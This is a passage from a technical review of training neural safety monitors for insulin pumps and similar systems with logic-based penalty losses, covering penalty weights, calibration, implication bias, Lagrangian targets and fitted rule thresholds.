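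In the case study, a medical robot has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, give it to a patient in bed and return to its dock. It must avoid the furniture, obey a speed limit, and spend five seconds at the cabinet and at the bed. The researchers began with straight lines between the stops and sampled the path at 50 points, more densely where a collision was likely. An optimiser then moved the points 500 times to improve the margin, and the plotted result avoids the obstacles. This shows the gradient can repair one path under a complicated rule. The test involved no neural network, so it gives no evidence about forecasts for new inputs.

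### Rules about the order of events

In *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*, Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025) used rules that describe how a process actually runs. Their networks read the first activities of a case, such as the handling of a travel permit, and predict the rest. A typical rule is that activity b must eventually follow activity a. A program converts all the rules into an automaton, a set of states with a fixed transition for each activity. Some states are failing states, from which no continuation can satisfy the rules.

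The local loss checks one prediction at a time. It adds up the probabilities the network gives to next activities that lead to a failing state, and the penalty is −ln(1 − that sum). In the recorded case c, a, c, b, end, ending after a but before b would break the rule. If the network gives "end" a probability of 0.15 at the first step after a and 0.20 at the next, the loss averaged over the five steps is (−ln 0.85 − ln 0.80)/5, or 0.077.

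To compute the trace-level loss, the network completes the whole case several times, and the results are used to estimate the probability of satisfying the rules. Picking a single activity at each step would block the gradient, so the method uses Gumbel-Softmax, which makes a random choice that is nearly all-or-nothing but still differentiable. In the paper's example, three completed cases satisfy the rule with probabilities 0.17, 0.80 and 0.02, which average 0.33, so the loss is −ln 0.33 = 1.11. This loss works for any formula, but generating whole cases takes longer, and an early mistake affects the rest of the case.

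The researchers tested both losses on three real event logs. They replaced a share of the activities in the training data with random ones and measured how often the predicted cases satisfied all the rules. With an LSTM and the trace-level loss, the results at one of the tested weights were:

| Event log | Replaced activities | Training cases that still obeyed the rules | Predictions that obeyed, without → with loss |
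|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 10% | 53% | 85.0% → 100% |
| Sepsis | 40% | 4% | 58.9% → 99.8% |
| Closed IT problems (2013) | 10% | 80% | 99.8% → 100% |
| Closed IT problems (2013) | 40% | 35% | 90.5% → 100% |
| Travel permits (2020) | 10% | 51% | 99.6% → 100% |
| Travel permits (2020) | 40% | 5% | 79.6% → 100% |

The local loss did almost as well on the hardest case, Sepsis at 40%, reaching 98% to 99%. Transformers, a different type of network, gave similar results. In the IT and travel logs, the plain network already satisfied the rules almost perfectly at 10%, so the logic loss helped mainly when the training data were badly corrupted.

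The experiment by Mezini and colleagues favoured the rules because every test case obeyed all of them. They extracted the rules from the test data, kept those that held in at least 85% of cases, and then removed every case that broke any of these rules from both the training and the test data. Expert rules for real patients or vehicles would not hold in every case.

Even under these conditions, the predictions were about as similar to the recorded cases as the plain network's, although they obeyed the rules more often. The abstract reports better prediction accuracy, but the results section describes the similarity as comparable. This matters because a monitor depends on forecasts being close to what happens.

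### Penalising impossible forecasts

Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, applied a forecast penalty to the insulin pump in work that a journal accepted in June 2025. Their rules concern how fast the patient's state can change, so an accurate forecast of a hazard need not incur a penalty. For each forecast step, they define a reachable set of states within a fixed distance of the state before it. The loss is:

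loss = η × forecast error + (1 − η) × Σ distance from the reachable set

The distance is zero when the forecast is inside the set. Otherwise, the program finds the nearest reachable state and measures how far the forecast is from it, for example by the squared difference. η balances the two terms. Because the distances are summed over time, every impossible step contributes to the gradient, which would not happen with a hard minimum.

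The system's path planner limits the fall in glucose to 5 mg/dL per five-minute step. Under that limit, the earlier forecast of 95, 84, 76 and 68 falls too fast at every step. The excess is 6, 3 and 3, and the squared excesses add up to 54. A slower decline to the same value is treated differently:

| Forecast | Margin of "always above 70" | Summed squared distance from the reachable set |
|---|---|---|
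| 95, 84, 76, 68 | −2 | 54 |
| 80, 76, 72, 68 | −2 | 0 |

A penalty on the safety rule would push both forecasts upwards. The reachability penalty does not change the second, so the monitor can raise its alarm. But the method depends on the limit being right. If a patient's glucose can really fall by 8 mg/dL in five minutes, the penalty favours a forecast that falls too slowly, and the alarm may come late.

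The best test of this loss compares two LSTM-based forecasters with the same architecture, one trained with the penalty and one without. Zhou and colleagues trained separate models for each patient on 75% of the simulated runs and tested them on the rest, rotating through four splits. They counted a whole run as one case:

| Simulator and forecast length | Forecast error (mg/dL), plain → penalty | Missed hazards | False alarms |
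|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym, 30 minutes | 0.61 → 0.38 | 0.8% → 0% | 1.7% → 0.3% |
| Glucosym, 2 hours | 2.34 → 1.46 | 3.7% → 1.4% | 9.1% → 6.1% |
| UVA-Padova, 30 minutes | 3.14 → 2.85 | 4.5% → 0% | 8.2% → 1.2% |
| UVA-Padova, 2 hours | 7.66 → 7.20 | 21.3% → 1.5% | 9.1% → 3.9% |

All the error rates fell. Forecast error dropped by about 38% on Glucosym but by only 6% to 9% on UVA-Padova, which also simulates sensor noise. The finding that no hazards were missed applies only to the 30-minute forecasts.

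The largest improvement, a drop in missed hazards from 21.3% to 1.5%, is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The forecast error in that row fell by just 6%. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.90 for the plain network, but the network's error rates and the overall share of hazardous runs imply about 0.81. Averaging over patients with different hazard rates might explain the difference between the two F1 values, but the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

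Besides training with the penalties, KnowSafe plans a path back to safe glucose levels and chooses insulin doses to follow it. The full system prevented 92.8% of the hazards in simulation. A version without expert knowledge, which lacked both the penalties and the planner's safety limits, prevented 52.7%. Another version kept the penalties but chose doses without a planner, and it prevented 88.5%. Zhou and colleagues did not test the full planner with networks trained without the penalties, so the penalties' share of the improvement is unknown.

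Evidence from real patients is also indirect. On data from a clinical trial with 45 participants, the penalty-trained forecaster had an error of 6.35 mg/dL, compared with 7.19 for an earlier model based on differential equations. The two models are of different types, and the comparison did not include a plain LSTM. The trial data contain too few hazards to test the alarms.

KnowSafe uses STL rules in the loss of its dosing network. One rule requires more insulin within a set time if glucose is above target and rising while the insulin on board is low and falling. KnowSafe converts the network's dose into "increase", "decrease", "keep" or "stop", adds up the weights of the rules that this action breaks, and maps the total to a penalty. A small change in dose usually leaves the category unchanged, so the penalty as published has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and an implementation would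 need a smooth replacement for the categories. In the experiments, the dosing network trained with this loss had a lower error than the one trained without it, and the difference grew with sequence length.

### Satisfying a rule by avoiding its condition

Many safety rules have the form "if A, then B", and a forecast can satisfy such a rule by making A false. Researchers call the resulting distortion in training "implication bias". The margin of "if A, then B" is the larger of the margin of B and the negated margin of A.

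Suppose the rule is "if glucose is below 80 now, it rises above 90 within half an hour", and the network forecasts 78 for the first reading and a later peak of 84. The first reading is 2 below 80, so the margin for "glucose is not below 80" is −2. The peak is 6 short of 90, so the margin for the recovery is −6. A hard maximum picks the larger margin, −2, and sends the whole gradient to the first reading. Training then raises that forecast from 78 towards 80, where the rule no longer applies, and leaves the predicted recovery unchanged, so the monitor conceals the low reading that the rule was written for. With a soft maximum of sharpness 0.1, about 60% of the gradient still goes to the first reading.

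The disagreement penalty avoids this problem because its rules use recorded measurements. A forecasting network can get similar protection if the program treats A as fixed and passes the gradient only through B. Engineers can also take A from the recorded trace, so that the penalty applies whenever the patient's measured glucose was below 80. Either way, the rule can no longer help correct the forecast of A, which may itself be wrong.

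The two losses of Mezini and colleagues differ in the same way. The local loss follows the recorded case, so once activity *a* has happened, the network can lower this loss only by not ending the case too soon. The trace-level loss uses activities that the network generated, so predicting *a* less often would also lower it. The share of predictions that obey the rules is not enough to tell whether the network stopped ending cases too soon or predicted *a* less often.

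Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured this effect in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to choose actions. In one test, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. If it steps on an "activation" square, it must later visit a "reset" square. Two eight-move routes reach the goal and satisfy the rule, but only one includes the activation square. Bacchiani tests whether the reset clause mattered on a route by checking whether the route would still satisfy the rule if a reset were impossible. If it would, the clause is vacuous on that route.

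He trained 50 agents with each of three reward schemes and compared each agent with others that had similar success and task rewards. Agents that received a single reward for satisfying the whole formula had a vacuity score 0.24 higher than comparable agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that also received intermediate rewards for progress towards satisfying it scored 0.17 lower than comparable agents. For agents trained on the task reward alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Bacchiani proved that both formula-based schemes have the same best policies, so the difference between them came from how the agents learned.

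In a taxi task, every trained agent satisfied the rule by avoiding the condition that would have required a maintenance visit. The results therefore don't show what the agents would do if maintenance became necessary. The environments were small enough for exact calculation, so the figures may not carry over to large networks or continuous signals such as glucose.

One can test whether a clause influenced training by weakening it, retraining and comparing the results. Bacchiani proved that this test can mislead when the reward depends only on whether the formula is satisfied. A policy that always satisfies the strict version also always satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal under both. The trained policies may therefore differ only because the learner happened to find different, equally good solutions.

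Engineers can check a forecasting monitor for vacuous satisfaction without retraining it. For the rule about recovery from readings below 80, they would count how often the forecasts go below 80 and compare this with the recorded traces. If 10% of the recordings go below 80 but only 4% of the forecasts do, the network is missing low readings, even if every forecast satisfies the rule.

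## Choosing the weight between labels and rules

The penalty weight w determines which output p minimizes the loss when a label and a rule contradict each other. When a rule flags a sample (r = 1) but no hazard follows (label 0), the loss is −ln(1 − p) + w(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is 1/(1 − p) − w. For w up to 1, the slope is never negative, so the loss is lowest at p = 0, which matches the label. For w above 1, the loss is lowest at p = 1 − 1/w, which is 0.33 for w = 1.5, 0.5 for w = 2 and 0.75 for w = 4. If the monitor raises an alarm at p = 0.5, its decision on this sample changes from no alarm to alarm at w = 2.

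### How the weight shifts the alarm threshold

In practice a monitor sees many samples that look alike, and a hazard follows some of them and not others. Call such a group a context, and let h be the share of its samples that a hazard follows. If the rules flag the context, the average loss is:

−h·ln p − (1 − h)·ln(1 − p) + w(1 − p)

Setting the slope to zero and multiplying by p(1 − p) gives an equation for the best output:

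w·p² + (1 − w)·p − h = 0

With no penalty (w = 0), the equation reduces to p = h, so the network outputs the true hazard rate. Setting p = 0.5 shows that the monitor raises an alarm in a flagged context when the hazard rate exceeds 1/2 − w/4.

If the rules do not flag the context, the penalty is w·p, and the equation becomes w·p² − (1 + w)·p + h = 0. The hazard rate must then exceed 1/2 + w/4 before the monitor raises an alarm. For a context in which a hazard follows 10% of the samples, the results are:

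| Weight w | Output if flagged | Output if not flagged | Hazard rate needed for an alarm if flagged | Hazard rate needed if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 25% | 75% |
| 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0% | 100% |

The monitor papers do not contain this calculation. It follows from their published loss if the network is flexible enough to fit each context separately and training reaches the minimum.

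Under that assumption, the penalty works like a change in how heavily each kind of error counts. A threshold of 25% is right if a missed hazard is three times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 75% is right if a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed hazard. At w = 1, the monitor uses the 25% threshold in contexts that the rules flag and the 75% threshold in all others. If engineers mainly fear missed hazards, this helps in flagged contexts but hurts in contexts that the rules overlook, where the monitor stays silent even if a hazard follows 70% of the samples.

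The useful range of weights is also narrow. At w = 2 and above, the monitor raises an alarm in every flagged context with any hazards and in no others, so its decisions match the rules. An engineer who wants the labels to affect the monitor's decisions has to choose a weight between 0 and 2.

The effect stays the same size as the training set grows. Both terms of the loss are averages over the same samples, so a flagged context with a hazard rate of 10% has a best output of 0.32 at w = 1 whether the training set contains a hundred such samples or a million. An expert's prior opinion normally counts for less as evidence accumulates, but a fixed penalty weight keeps its full influence even when there are enough labels to estimate the hazard rate accurately.

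This calculation holds only approximately for real networks. All contexts share the same network weights, so a penalty in one context also changes the outputs in others. A network may also be unable to distinguish flagged samples from unflagged ones, for example because averaging its inputs hides a change of direction that the rules depend on. If a share q of these indistinguishable samples is flagged, the calculation holds with w replaced by w(2q − 1). When half of them are flagged, the penalty pushes the output equally in both directions and has no net effect.

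### Outputs that are no longer probabilities

A monitor is calibrated if its outputs match observed frequencies, so that a hazard follows about 30% of the samples with an output of 0.3. Cross-entropy alone encourages this, because its best output is p = h. The penalty breaks the link. Solving the two equations for h gives:

flagged: h = p − w·p(1 − p)

not flagged: h = p + w·p(1 − p)

At w = 1, an output of 0.32 corresponds to a hazard rate of 10% in a flagged context and 54% in an unflagged one. A clinician who read both as "about one in three" would greatly overestimate the first risk and greatly underestimate the second. When w is above 1, the output in a flagged context also has a minimum, which is 0.375 at w = 1.6, even if no hazard has ever followed.

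The usual calibration check can miss this because it groups all samples with similar outputs and compares their average output with the share that are hazards. If half the samples with an output of 0.32 are flagged, the hazard rate across all samples with that output is the average of 10% and 54%, or 32%, so the monitor looks perfectly calibrated. Engineers have to check flagged and unflagged samples separately.

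They can also undo the distortion with a program that computes the verdict while the pump is running and applies the matching formula. This correction is exact only for the idealised network. A real one would need two correction curves fitted to labelled data. In the idealised case, a plain monitor with one alarm threshold for flagged contexts and another for unflagged ones would raise the same alarms as the penalty-trained monitor and stay calibrated.

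Zhou and colleagues report false-positive and false-negative rates, accuracy and F1. These metrics depend only on whether the monitor raised an alarm, so they cannot reveal a loss of calibration.

### How the monitor papers set the weight

In their journal paper, Zhou and colleagues write that the right value of w depends on the design requirements and the scenario, and that a larger value lets the rules interfere more with training. They chose a value that made the added loss comparable to the original one. The 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues explains only that w sets the degree of interference. Neither paper gives the value used or reports results for more than one value, so their results describe a single threshold shift of unknown size.

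It is easy to choose a weight that makes the two terms equal, but that weight depends on when one compares them. An untrained network outputs about 0.5 for everything, which gives a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, and an unweighted penalty of 0.5. Equal terms then require a weight of 1.39. With this weight, the monitor raises an alarm only if the hazard rate is at least 15% in flagged contexts or 85% in the others.

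Late in training, if the network is calibrated, the average penalty before weighting equals the rate at which the rules and labels disagree. The gap |p − r| is 1 − h in a flagged context, which is the share of samples there with label 0, and h in an unflagged context, which is the share with label 1. In both cases, the gap is the share of samples whose labels disagree with the rules.

The accuracy of the rules alone gives a rough idea of how often the rules and labels disagree, although the papers calculate accuracy with a tolerance window. The rule-based monitor in the 2022 paper had an accuracy of 0.87 on Glucosym and 0.61 on T1DS2013, so rules and labels disagreed on roughly 13% and 39% of the samples. The journal paper reports 0.96 on Glucosym and 0.98 on T1DS2013 for its rules with unrefined thresholds, and 0.76 on OpenPilot. The large difference between the papers on T1DS2013 may come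 partly from the thresholds on insulin on board, which the 2022 rules lack.

Suppose the cross-entropy has fallen to 0.08 by the time of the comparison. With 39% disagreement, making the two terms equal requires a weight of about 0.2, which barely moves the alarm threshold. With 2% disagreement, it requires a weight of 4, and the rules override the labels completely. The method sensibly gives a low weight to rules that often contradict the labels. But "comparable" terms can produce anything from a monitor that the rules barely affect to one that copies them, and readers of the papers cannot tell where the tested monitors fall in that range.

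### A search over fifteen weights

Engineers can instead train the network at several weights and compare the results. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) did this for image classifiers in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*. They compared several differentiable logics, which turn a logical formula into a number that training can reduce. One, DL2, gives 0 to a true formula and a larger number the further the formula is from being true. The others are fuzzy logics, which differ mainly in how they calculate "and" and "if … then".

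One constraint concerned similar classes. For example, if a network gives "T-shirt" a probability of at least 0.1, it must give "shirt" at least as high a probability as "ankle boot". Another, for German traffic signs, required the total probability of each group of related signs, such as speed limits, to be close to 0 or close to 1. To make the labels less useful, the researchers used only 10% of the clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), 50% of a set of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) and 90% of the traffic signs (GTSRB), and gave 10% of the training images a wrong label.

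For every combination of images and logic, they trained networks at fifteen weights from 0 to 10 and picked the weight with the best combination of two scores. Prediction accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly, and constraint accuracy measures how often its outputs satisfy the constraint. These are some of the results:

| Images and logic | Chosen weight | Prediction accuracy, without → with | Constraint accuracy, without → with |
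|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, DL2 | 0.6 | 77.6% → 77.9% | 84.3% → 89.2% |
| Clothing, sigmoidal Reichenbach | 0.8 | 77.6% → 77.1% | 84.3% → 93.6% |
| Clothing, Łukasiewicz | 4 | 77.6% → 64.6% | 84.3% → 97.3% |
| Photographs, Reichenbach | 0.8 | 79.1% → 79.1% | 48.7% → 80.5% |
| Photographs, Goguen | 10 | 79.1% → 74.8% | 48.7% → 88.7% |
| Traffic signs, DL2 | 7 | 89.9% → 88.2% | 50.0% → 77.3% |
| Traffic signs, Łukasiewicz | 5 | 89.9% → 85.3% | 50.0% → 78.4% |

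The results of Flinkow and colleagues are less uniform than their summary, in which every logic clearly improves constraint accuracy and slightly lowers prediction accuracy. Prediction accuracy rose by a fraction of a point in two cases and fell by more than ten points in three. On the clothing images, two logics lowered constraint accuracy from 84% to about 80%.

They suggest that accuracy may fall because the constraints contain no knowledge that helps with classification, or because obeying them conflicts with accuracy, as resistance to manipulated images sometimes does. Both explanations could apply to a safety monitor. A rule about falling glucose may repeat information already in the labels, and a cautious rule that flags harmless situations conflicts with the labels.

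The search had problems that a monitor designer would also meet. Accuracy rose and fell as the weight changed, so results at two weights did not predict the result between them. Short training runs did not reliably show which weight would be best in a full run. With a badly chosen weight, a logic that should do well could do worse than one that should do badly. In the Goguen case, the chosen weight was the largest tested, so a larger one might have scored higher. Flinkow and colleagues say the approach takes too much computation for real applications.

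The number of training runs multiplies for monitors, because Zhou and colleagues trained a separate network for each patient. Testing fifteen weights for twenty patients, with two network types and four rounds of cross-validation, would take 2,400 training runs. The derivation above would narrow the search to weights between 0 and 2, but only for the disagreement penalty. The image experiments used other penalties, so a weight of 0.8 in those experiments has no fixed equivalent for a monitor.

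### Balancing the gradients

In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (2024), a fuller version of the study, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan replaced the grid with GradNorm, which learns the weights of the loss terms. They write that the grid took a lot of time, was unlikely to find the best weights and had made the earlier comparison unfair. GradNorm compares the gradients of the loss terms and adjusts the weights when a gradient is too large or too small, so that the terms train at similar rates. The user sets only the strength of this balancing.

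They also stopped relying on the training images to break the constraints. For each image, a search looked for a slightly altered copy that violated the constraint, and training used that copy. Constraint security, the share of such altered test images that still satisfy the constraint, rose sharply:

| Images and constraint | Prediction accuracy, without → with | Constraint security, without → with |
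|---|---|---|
| Digits, stable output (DL2) | 99.2% → 93.0% | 0.02% → 80.8% |
| Digits, stable output (fuzzy) | 99.2% → 91.0% | 0.02% → 93.5% |
| Clothing, stable output (DL2) | 89.8% → 79.2% | 0.02% → 58.1% |
| Clothing, stable output (fuzzy) | 89.8% → 75.2% | 0.02% → 86.9% |
| Traffic signs, groups (Łukasiewicz) | 98.7% → 98.1% | 63.6% → 94.2% |

The traffic-sign network gained 31 points of constraint security and lost less than one point of accuracy. On the clothing images, the fuzzy logic lowered accuracy by more than 14 points. GradNorm can't determine whether that drop is acceptable, because it balances training speeds without accounting for the harm each kind of error causes. For an insulin pump, equal training rates for labels and rules would be an arbitrary choice. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) describes an implication bias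 that can also make a high compliance score misleading.

### A weight that grows as violations shrink

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, avoid choosing a weight by treating the violation as a random quantity. For each sample, μ measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the constraint, and the ideal value is 0. The method describes the network's violations by a bell curve, cut off at zero, with centre μ and width δ, and it penalises the distance between this curve and a spike at zero. Apart from a small correction term, the rule part of the loss is:

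ln δ + μ² / (2δ²)

The squared violation μ² is multiplied by 1/(2δ²), so the width δ takes the place of the weight. Training alternates between updating the network and updating δ. For a fixed network, the best δ² is the average of μ² over the samples (the paper prints the average of μ itself). The factor is therefore 2 when the typical violation is 0.5, and it rises to 50 when the typical violation falls to 0.1. The term ln δ keeps the method from making δ very large, which would make the penalty negligible.

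Li and colleagues describe the result as a game between accuracy and compliance. They prove that the algorithm converges to a set that includes the local equilibria, the points where it can no longer improve both at once. In one example, they removed the labels from all images of the digit 6 and supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network then reached 98.8% accuracy, about as high as with all the labels.

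That rule is almost always true, whereas a monitor's rules are less reliable. Suppose the violation is the gap |p − r|, and the rules disagree with the labels on a share q of the samples. If the network can fit every sample separately, the best gap is δ on each conflicting sample and zero on the others, so the updated δ² is q times the old δ². With q = 0.13, the output on a flagged sample with label 0 rises from 0.64 after one round to 0.87 after two and 0.95 after three, and continues towards 1. With the update as printed, the output stops at 1 − q, or 0.87, so the rule overrides the label in both versions. Li and colleagues did not test monitors, but based on this calculation, their method seems to need either rules that engineers are sure of or a lower limit on δ.

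### Setting a target for violations

Lagrangian methods also adapt the weight, but engineers state how much violation they will accept. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a simple version. After each training step, a program measures the violation v and compares it with the target ε:

w ← max(0, w + η·(v − ε))

The network then takes its usual gradient step with the new weight. Here η is a step size, and w usually starts at zero. Suppose the average gap between a monitor's outputs and the rule verdicts is 0.13, the target is 0.08 and η is 0.5. The weight then rises by 0.025. If the gap later falls to 0.06, the weight drops by 0.01 per step, and the labels regain influence. Setting η to 0 gives a fixed penalty.

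Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed weight sets how much of one goal to trade for another, whereas engineers usually know what level they want to reach. In one of their examples, half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable fixed weight took seven full training runs, while a Lagrangian method can reach the target in one. In another example, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried came within a percentage point of that target, but the Lagrangian method did, across step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude.

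Some targets can't be reached with any fixed weight. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit such as 0.5, which gives x = π/6. With a penalty of c·sin x, the minimum is at π/2 for any c below 1 and at 0 for any c above 1, so the result either breaks the limit or keeps sin x much lower than necessary. The Lagrangian method found the right answer, but only with a more elaborate update that damps its swings. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes another way to steady the process, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds the square of the violation to the loss.

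The disagreement penalty does not cause such a jump in the idealised case, because the loss for each context has a single minimum that moves smoothly with w. Some fixed weight would therefore reach any achievable target, and the Lagrangian method mainly removes the need to search for it. In a real network, the loss is not convex in the network's parameters, so this is no longer guaranteed.

Engineers can choose a monitor's target by comparing it with the average gap of a calibrated plain monitor, which equals the rate at which rules and labels disagree. If that rate is 13%, any target of 0.13 or more is met without a penalty, and w falls to zero. A lower target forces the outputs away from the observed hazard rates, so the difference between 0.13 and the target measures how far engineers are willing to depart from the data.

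A target of zero would be a mistake because the gap is never negative, so w could only rise. Once w passed 2, the monitor would make the same decisions as the rules. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes a related method that penalises the absolute size of violations and adjusts the multipliers between rounds of training. The method reduced violations, sometimes substantially, but the trained models still violated the constraints on almost all new cases.

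A single weight also controls only average compliance across the rules. A monitor could meet the target by following the eleven easy rules closely and ignoring the twelfth. Engineers could give each rule its own target and weight if each rule flags enough training samples for a stable measurement. They could then enforce rule 10, which calls for stopping insulin at very low glucose, more strictly than the rules that flag many harmless situations.

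The case for targets is strongest when a requirement is non-negotiable. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may work better for a preference. Most of the pump rules are closer to preferences, because the hazard they predict often doesn't occur.

### Switching the penalty on or off during training

A schedule changes the weight at times fixed in advance. For two of their constraints, Flinkow and colleagues trained for 10 of the 50 epochs (passes through the training data) without the logical loss and then switched it on:

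w = 0 for epochs 1 to 10, then the logic term joins the loss

They wanted the network to make accurate predictions before the constraint began to guide it. But if the disagreement penalty starts late, a network that has spent ten epochs learning to output 0.01 for a flagged context will hardly respond to it. At w = 2, the combined gradient on a flagged sample with label 0 and an output of 0.01 is only about −0.01, although the best output is 0.5.

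The opposite schedule starts with the penalty and reduces it to zero. If training then continues long enough, p returns to h in contexts with many labels, so the monitor is calibrated there again. Any lasting effect of the rules would be in contexts with few labels, which is where engineers want it. None of the monitor papers tested this schedule, and long training may also erase the effect of the rules in rare situations.

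Changing the weight during training complicates early stopping, which Zhou and colleagues used to end training when validation results stopped improving. If the validation loss includes the penalty, changing the weight changes the loss even if the network's outputs stay the same. Basing early stopping on a score that does not include w, such as cross-entropy or F1, avoids this problem.

### What validation traces can reveal about the weight

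Each method leaves some choices to engineers, and each choice requires data:

| Method | What engineers still choose | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable size | when to compare the terms | training traces |
| Grid search | the weights to try and the score to maximise | labelled held-out traces with enough hazards |
| GradNorm | the strength of the balancing | labelled held-out traces, to judge the lost accuracy |
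| Li and colleagues | a lower limit on δ, if the rules are fallible | labelled held-out traces, to find labels that the rules overrode |
| Lagrangian | the target and the step size | labelled traces to set the target, and any new traces to check it |
| Schedule | the switching time and the final weight | labelled held-out traces for every pair of settings |

The Lagrangian check can use unlabelled recordings because the gap |p − r| does not depend on the label. The check is still necessary because a network that meets the target on its training traces may not meet it on new ones.

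Labelled hazards can be scarce even in a large simulation. In the pump experiments, Zhou and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training traces for validation, about 71 per patient. For the patient with the lowest hazard rate, 6.7%, only about five of those traces would contain a hazard. One extra miss would raise the false-negative rate by about 20 percentage points, so the rate is far too coarse for choosing between weights of 0.5 and 1. Engineers also have to keep each trace whole when they split the data, because neighbouring five-minute samples are nearly identical.

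More traces of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the best weight, but only for that kind of trace. Suppose the rules flag a context in which the hazard rate is 10% among the training patients, because their controller usually corrects the dose in time. A monitor trained without the rules raises no alarm there. With a weight above 1.6 it does, and nine out of ten of those alarms are false, so a search on validation traces from the same patients will lead to a lower weight. But if the hazard rate in that context is 60% for a new patient whose controller corrects more slowly, most of the alarms would be correct, and the higher weight would be better for that patient.

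One cannot use the validation traces to tell this patient from another whose hazard rate is also 10%. The search can also err in the other direction, by selecting a weight that raises F1 on validation traces only because it moves the alarm threshold to a better value for that simulator. The same shift may do harm elsewhere.

A better search would leave out one patient, type of fault or controller at a time, train on the rest and choose the weight that does best on the data left out. To leave out patients, engineers would have to train one monitor on several patients together. Leaving out each of the ten Glucosym profiles in turn, with fifteen weights to try, takes 150 training runs for each type of network. The final test then needs another patient, because the search used all ten to choose the weight.

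## Using the same rules without a training penalty

A specification penalty requires a choice of weight and distorts the network's probabilities. It is worth using only if it works better than simpler uses of the same rules. Engineers can fit the rules' thresholds to data and use the rules as the monitor, or run them alongside a network trained without the penalty. They can also calibrate a network on held-out runs, or learn new rules from recorded traces.

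### Fitting the thresholds to hazardous traces

The hazard analysis leaves thresholds unspecified, such as β in "insulin on board above β". Zhou and colleagues set them from data and use the finished STL rules to raise the alarms. This tuned-rule monitor contains no neural network.

The fitting uses only traces that ended in a hazard. For the condition IOB > β, each trace has a margin r, the measured insulin on board minus β, and the condition catches the trace if r is positive. Suppose three hazardous traces had 2.0, 2.6 and 3.4 units of insulin on board. Thresholds of 0.5 and 1.9 both catch all three, but the lower one would cause repeated false alarms for a patient who often has one unit on board without coming to harm. Because the fitting includes no harmless traces, it cannot count false alarms directly. The only protection against them is to set the threshold as close to the hazardous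 traces as possible without missing any.

Minimising the squared margin would give a tight threshold, but it treats margins of −0.1 and +0.1 as equally good, and at −0.1 the rule misses the hazard. Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed a lopsided loss in 2021, averaged over the traces:

loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

The first term grows steeply when the margin is negative, and the second grows steadily when the threshold is too loose. Together they would have their minimum at exactly zero, and the third term moves it to a margin of about 0.5:

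| Margin r | Squared margin | Fitting loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 5.37 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.15 |

The journal paper has r instead of 1 in the last denominator. That version has its minimum at about 0.27, so the preferred margin is still small and positive.

The preferred margin has no unit, so the same value tightens some thresholds more than others. A margin of 0.5 mg/dL is negligible for glucose, but half a second of headway time is a quarter of a two-second following distance. Engineers would need to rescale the variables to make the thresholds comparably tight.

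Minimising the average loss also does not keep every margin positive. For the three traces above, the loss is lowest at β ≈ 2.1, which misses the first trace. Both papers add the constraint that no margin be negative, which keeps β at or below 2.0. One unusual trace can therefore loosen a rule considerably. A fourth hazardous trace with 0.5 units on board would push β down to 0.5, regardless of the other traces.

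Zhou and colleagues compared their method with TeLEx, an earlier program for learning STL thresholds, on 50 simulation runs of one simulated patient. Fitting took an average of 0.02 seconds with their method and 21.79 seconds with TeLEx, and the resulting monitors had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.60, respectively. They attribute the difference to tighter thresholds. They call these experiments preliminary, and the size of the gap may differ for other patients.

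Thresholds fitted to fault-free runs missed 27% of the hazards, while thresholds fitted to runs with injected faults missed 2%. A tuned-rule monitor therefore needs runs with faults to learn from, as a network does, although it learns only about a dozen numbers from them.

It adds very little run time. On a desktop computer, each check added 15.8 microseconds in the pump simulation and 2.6 microseconds in the driving simulation. The MLP added about 16 milliseconds in both and the LSTM about 18, so the rules were roughly a thousand times faster for the pump and six thousand times faster for the car. Even 18 milliseconds on such a computer is unimportant for a pump that acts every five minutes, but the difference matters more on a small embedded processor or in a system that acts many times a second.

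The rules also identify the type of hazard, because each rule applies to either too much or too little insulin. These two hazards need opposite corrections. When Zhou and colleagues retrained their learned monitors to identify the type of hazard as well as detect it, the false-negative rate rose by at least 14.3%.

The main weakness of a tuned-rule monitor is that it raises no alarm in a dangerous context that the experts overlooked when writing the rules. A network trained on labels may still learn to recognise such a context. Zhou and colleagues examined this weakness with a simulated attacker who knows all the rules and thresholds and tampers with the controller only while no rule's context applies. With the fitted thresholds, these attacks caused no hazards. When the researchers lowered the headway thresholds of the driving rules from their fitted values of between two and three seconds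 to below one second, some attacks caused hazards without an alarm. The researchers note that an attacker who found a dangerous context missing from the rules could exploit it in the same way.

### Joining two alarms

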